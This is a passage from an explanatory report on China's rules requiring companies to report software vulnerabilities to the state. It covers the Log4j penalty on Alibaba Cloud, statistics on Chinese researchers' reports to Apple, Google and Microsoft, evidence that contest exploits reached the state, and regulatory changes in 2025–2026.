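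Research published since 2021 is only weak evidence. Keen Lab's paper on the lane attack appeared in August 2021, a few weeks before the rules took effect. Alibaba's researchers published an attack on image classifiers in 2022 and released the program, although the rules prohibit tools made for attacks. But they had tested it only on research models, so there was no product flaw to report, and developers can also use the program to test their own models.

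### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The first well-known penalty involved a conventional bug. Log4j is a free library that a huge number of Java programs use to record events. In late 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found that an attacker could run code on a server just by getting it to record a certain line of text. Chen reported the flaw to the library's maker, the Apache Software Foundation in the United States, before anyone at Alibaba Cloud had told the Chinese authorities.

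In December 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud. Benincasa writes that the company was also fined, but this is doubtful because the headline of the news story he cites mentions only a suspension.

Duan and Xie interpret the rules as allowing Chen to tell Apache, and as giving someone who finds a flaw in another organization's product no duty to tell the ministry. The penalty has at least two possible explanations. Alibaba Cloud probably used Log4j in its own services, so it may have counted as the maker of an affected product. Or the ministry may have expected more from a partner than from other companies. Suspending a partnership fits the second explanation well, since the ministry could do so without proving a breach of the RMSV.

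Other labs had reason to be cautious in either case, because a company had been punished after its engineer followed normal international practice. A company is safest if it tells the ministry about a flaw no later than it tells the maker, even where the rules don't require it. Benincasa thinks the affair may have made Chinese researchers afraid to report to foreign companies.

### Reports to Apple, Google and Microsoft

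If many researchers had stopped reporting to foreign companies, those companies should have credited them with fewer flaws. Benincasa counted the flaws that Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android programme credited to researchers. The shares and monthly rates in the table come from his counts. The last column leaves out anonymous reports.

| Programme and period | Chinese reports | Per month | Share of all reports | Rest of the world per month |
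|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2017–2020 | 916 | 19 | 49% | 20 |
| Android, 2021–2023 | 680 | 19 | 37% | 33 |
| Microsoft, 2017–2020 | 863 | 18 | 27% | 33 |
| Microsoft, 2021–2023 | 783 | 22 | 18% | 91 |
| Apple, 2017–2020 | 307 | 6 | 15% | 20 |
| Apple, January 2021–January 2022 | 142 | 11 | 28% | 15 |

Benincasa gives the Chinese share of Android reports as 56% in the first period and 35% in the second. The first figure doesn't match his own count of 916 Chinese reports and 955 from elsewhere.

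Chinese researchers reported flaws at least as often in the second period, but their share of Android and Microsoft reports fell because the rest of the world reported much more. They did not obviously switch to reporting anonymously, at least at Microsoft, where anonymous reports fell from about 15 a month to 9.

The law could still have had an effect, however. Benincasa divides the periods at January 2021, eight months before the RMSV took effect, so a high count that spring could hide a later decline. Only five of the thirteen months in Apple's second period fall under the new rules. The counts also leave out flaws that researchers found but did not report to the maker. If Chinese teams found twice as many flaws as before and reported half of them, the table would look much the same.

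American sanctions explain some of the changes within China better than the RMSV does. The United States sanctioned Qihoo 360 more than a year before the RMSV took effect, and the company's share of Chinese reports to Android fell from almost 70% in the first period to 16% in the second. Google had also suspended the Android licence of the phone maker Huawei in 2019.

The totals held up partly because researchers who left Qihoo 360 kept reporting flaws after joining other companies. Oppo reported about 300 Android flaws in the second period, and Cyber Kunlun reported 319 to Microsoft. The sanctions may have caused some of these moves, so the two explanations partly overlap.

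None of this explains Tencent's decline very well. Its labs supplied about 13% of the Chinese reports to Microsoft from 2017 to 2020, then much less. Tencent was not the target of the 2020 sanctions, and the decline began around the time its teams stayed away from the Tianfu Cup. A company decision to keep a lower profile would explain both the decline and the absence, but there is no direct evidence of one.

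### Evidence that the state used the flaws

A duty to report means that the state could have known about a flaw, but it doesn't prove that anyone used it. The ministry that receives reports under the RMSV shares them, and Benincasa writes that the information becomes available to the MSS and to bodies linked to the military. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to the U.S. Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, goes further and states that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

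There is good evidence that one flaw reached the Chinese state. Zhao Qixun's iPhone exploit from the first Tianfu Cup was used to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, from shortly after the contest until Apple released a patch in January 2019. The victims and the timing strongly suggest that the state was responsible. This happened more than two years before the RMSV, so it is evidence about the contest rather than the law.

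In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, three days after a contestant demonstrated it at the Tianfu Cup. Microsoft's account suggests the attackers had early access. They could also have found the flaw independently or obtained it privately from someone at the contest.

The software company VMware wrote in 2022 that researchers had reported flaws from the same contest to the Chinese government "in accordance with their laws", but later withdrew the statement. Even if the statement was correct, it would show only that the flaws were reported, not that they were used. VMware had taken almost four months to patch the flaws.

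In leaked messages, staff at i-Soon, a contractor that hacked for Chinese government agencies, discussed getting exploits from the 2021 contest and wrote that the ministry passed such material to Jiangsu province every year. The messages are fairly credible because they were private conversations between insiders, but they describe a general practice and don't prove what happened to any particular flaw.

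All of this evidence concerns phones, servers and other ordinary software, not driving systems or AI models. Keen Lab also reported the flaws it found in Tesla's cars to Tesla, which fixed them and said it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the 2019 report.

Other governments also keep flaws secret. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the American National Security Agency. But Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, pointed out to Bloomberg that the agency doesn't require private researchers to report flaws to it.

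### Changes in 2025 and 2026

China amended its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective January 2026, according to LexisNexis China's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025). The amendment raised some penalties and added an article on AI that provides for research support and closer monitoring of risks. It did not replace the RMSV, which Chambers still treats as current.

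A draft standard released in July 2026 deals with AI more directly. It would classify and grade the security risks of AI applications, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). Such a scheme may suit a lane detector's mistakes better than rules about patches, because it can grade a risk that nobody knows how to remove.

Foreign companies have also begun to share less with Chinese ones. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare protection for customers. In July 2025 it restricted access for members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). It had been investigating whether a leak from the programme had led to a series of attacks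 on SharePoint, its software for sharing documents.

About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. Microsoft used to provide sample code that demonstrates a flaw, but these companies now get only a general written description, and only when the patch comes out, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Duan and Xie read the RMSV as not obliging the companies to report Microsoft's flaws within two days, because they didn't make the products, but Microsoft evidently did not want to rely on that distinction.

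Reports still travel in the other direction, including the Windows flaws that Yuki Chen found with Zhipu's language model.
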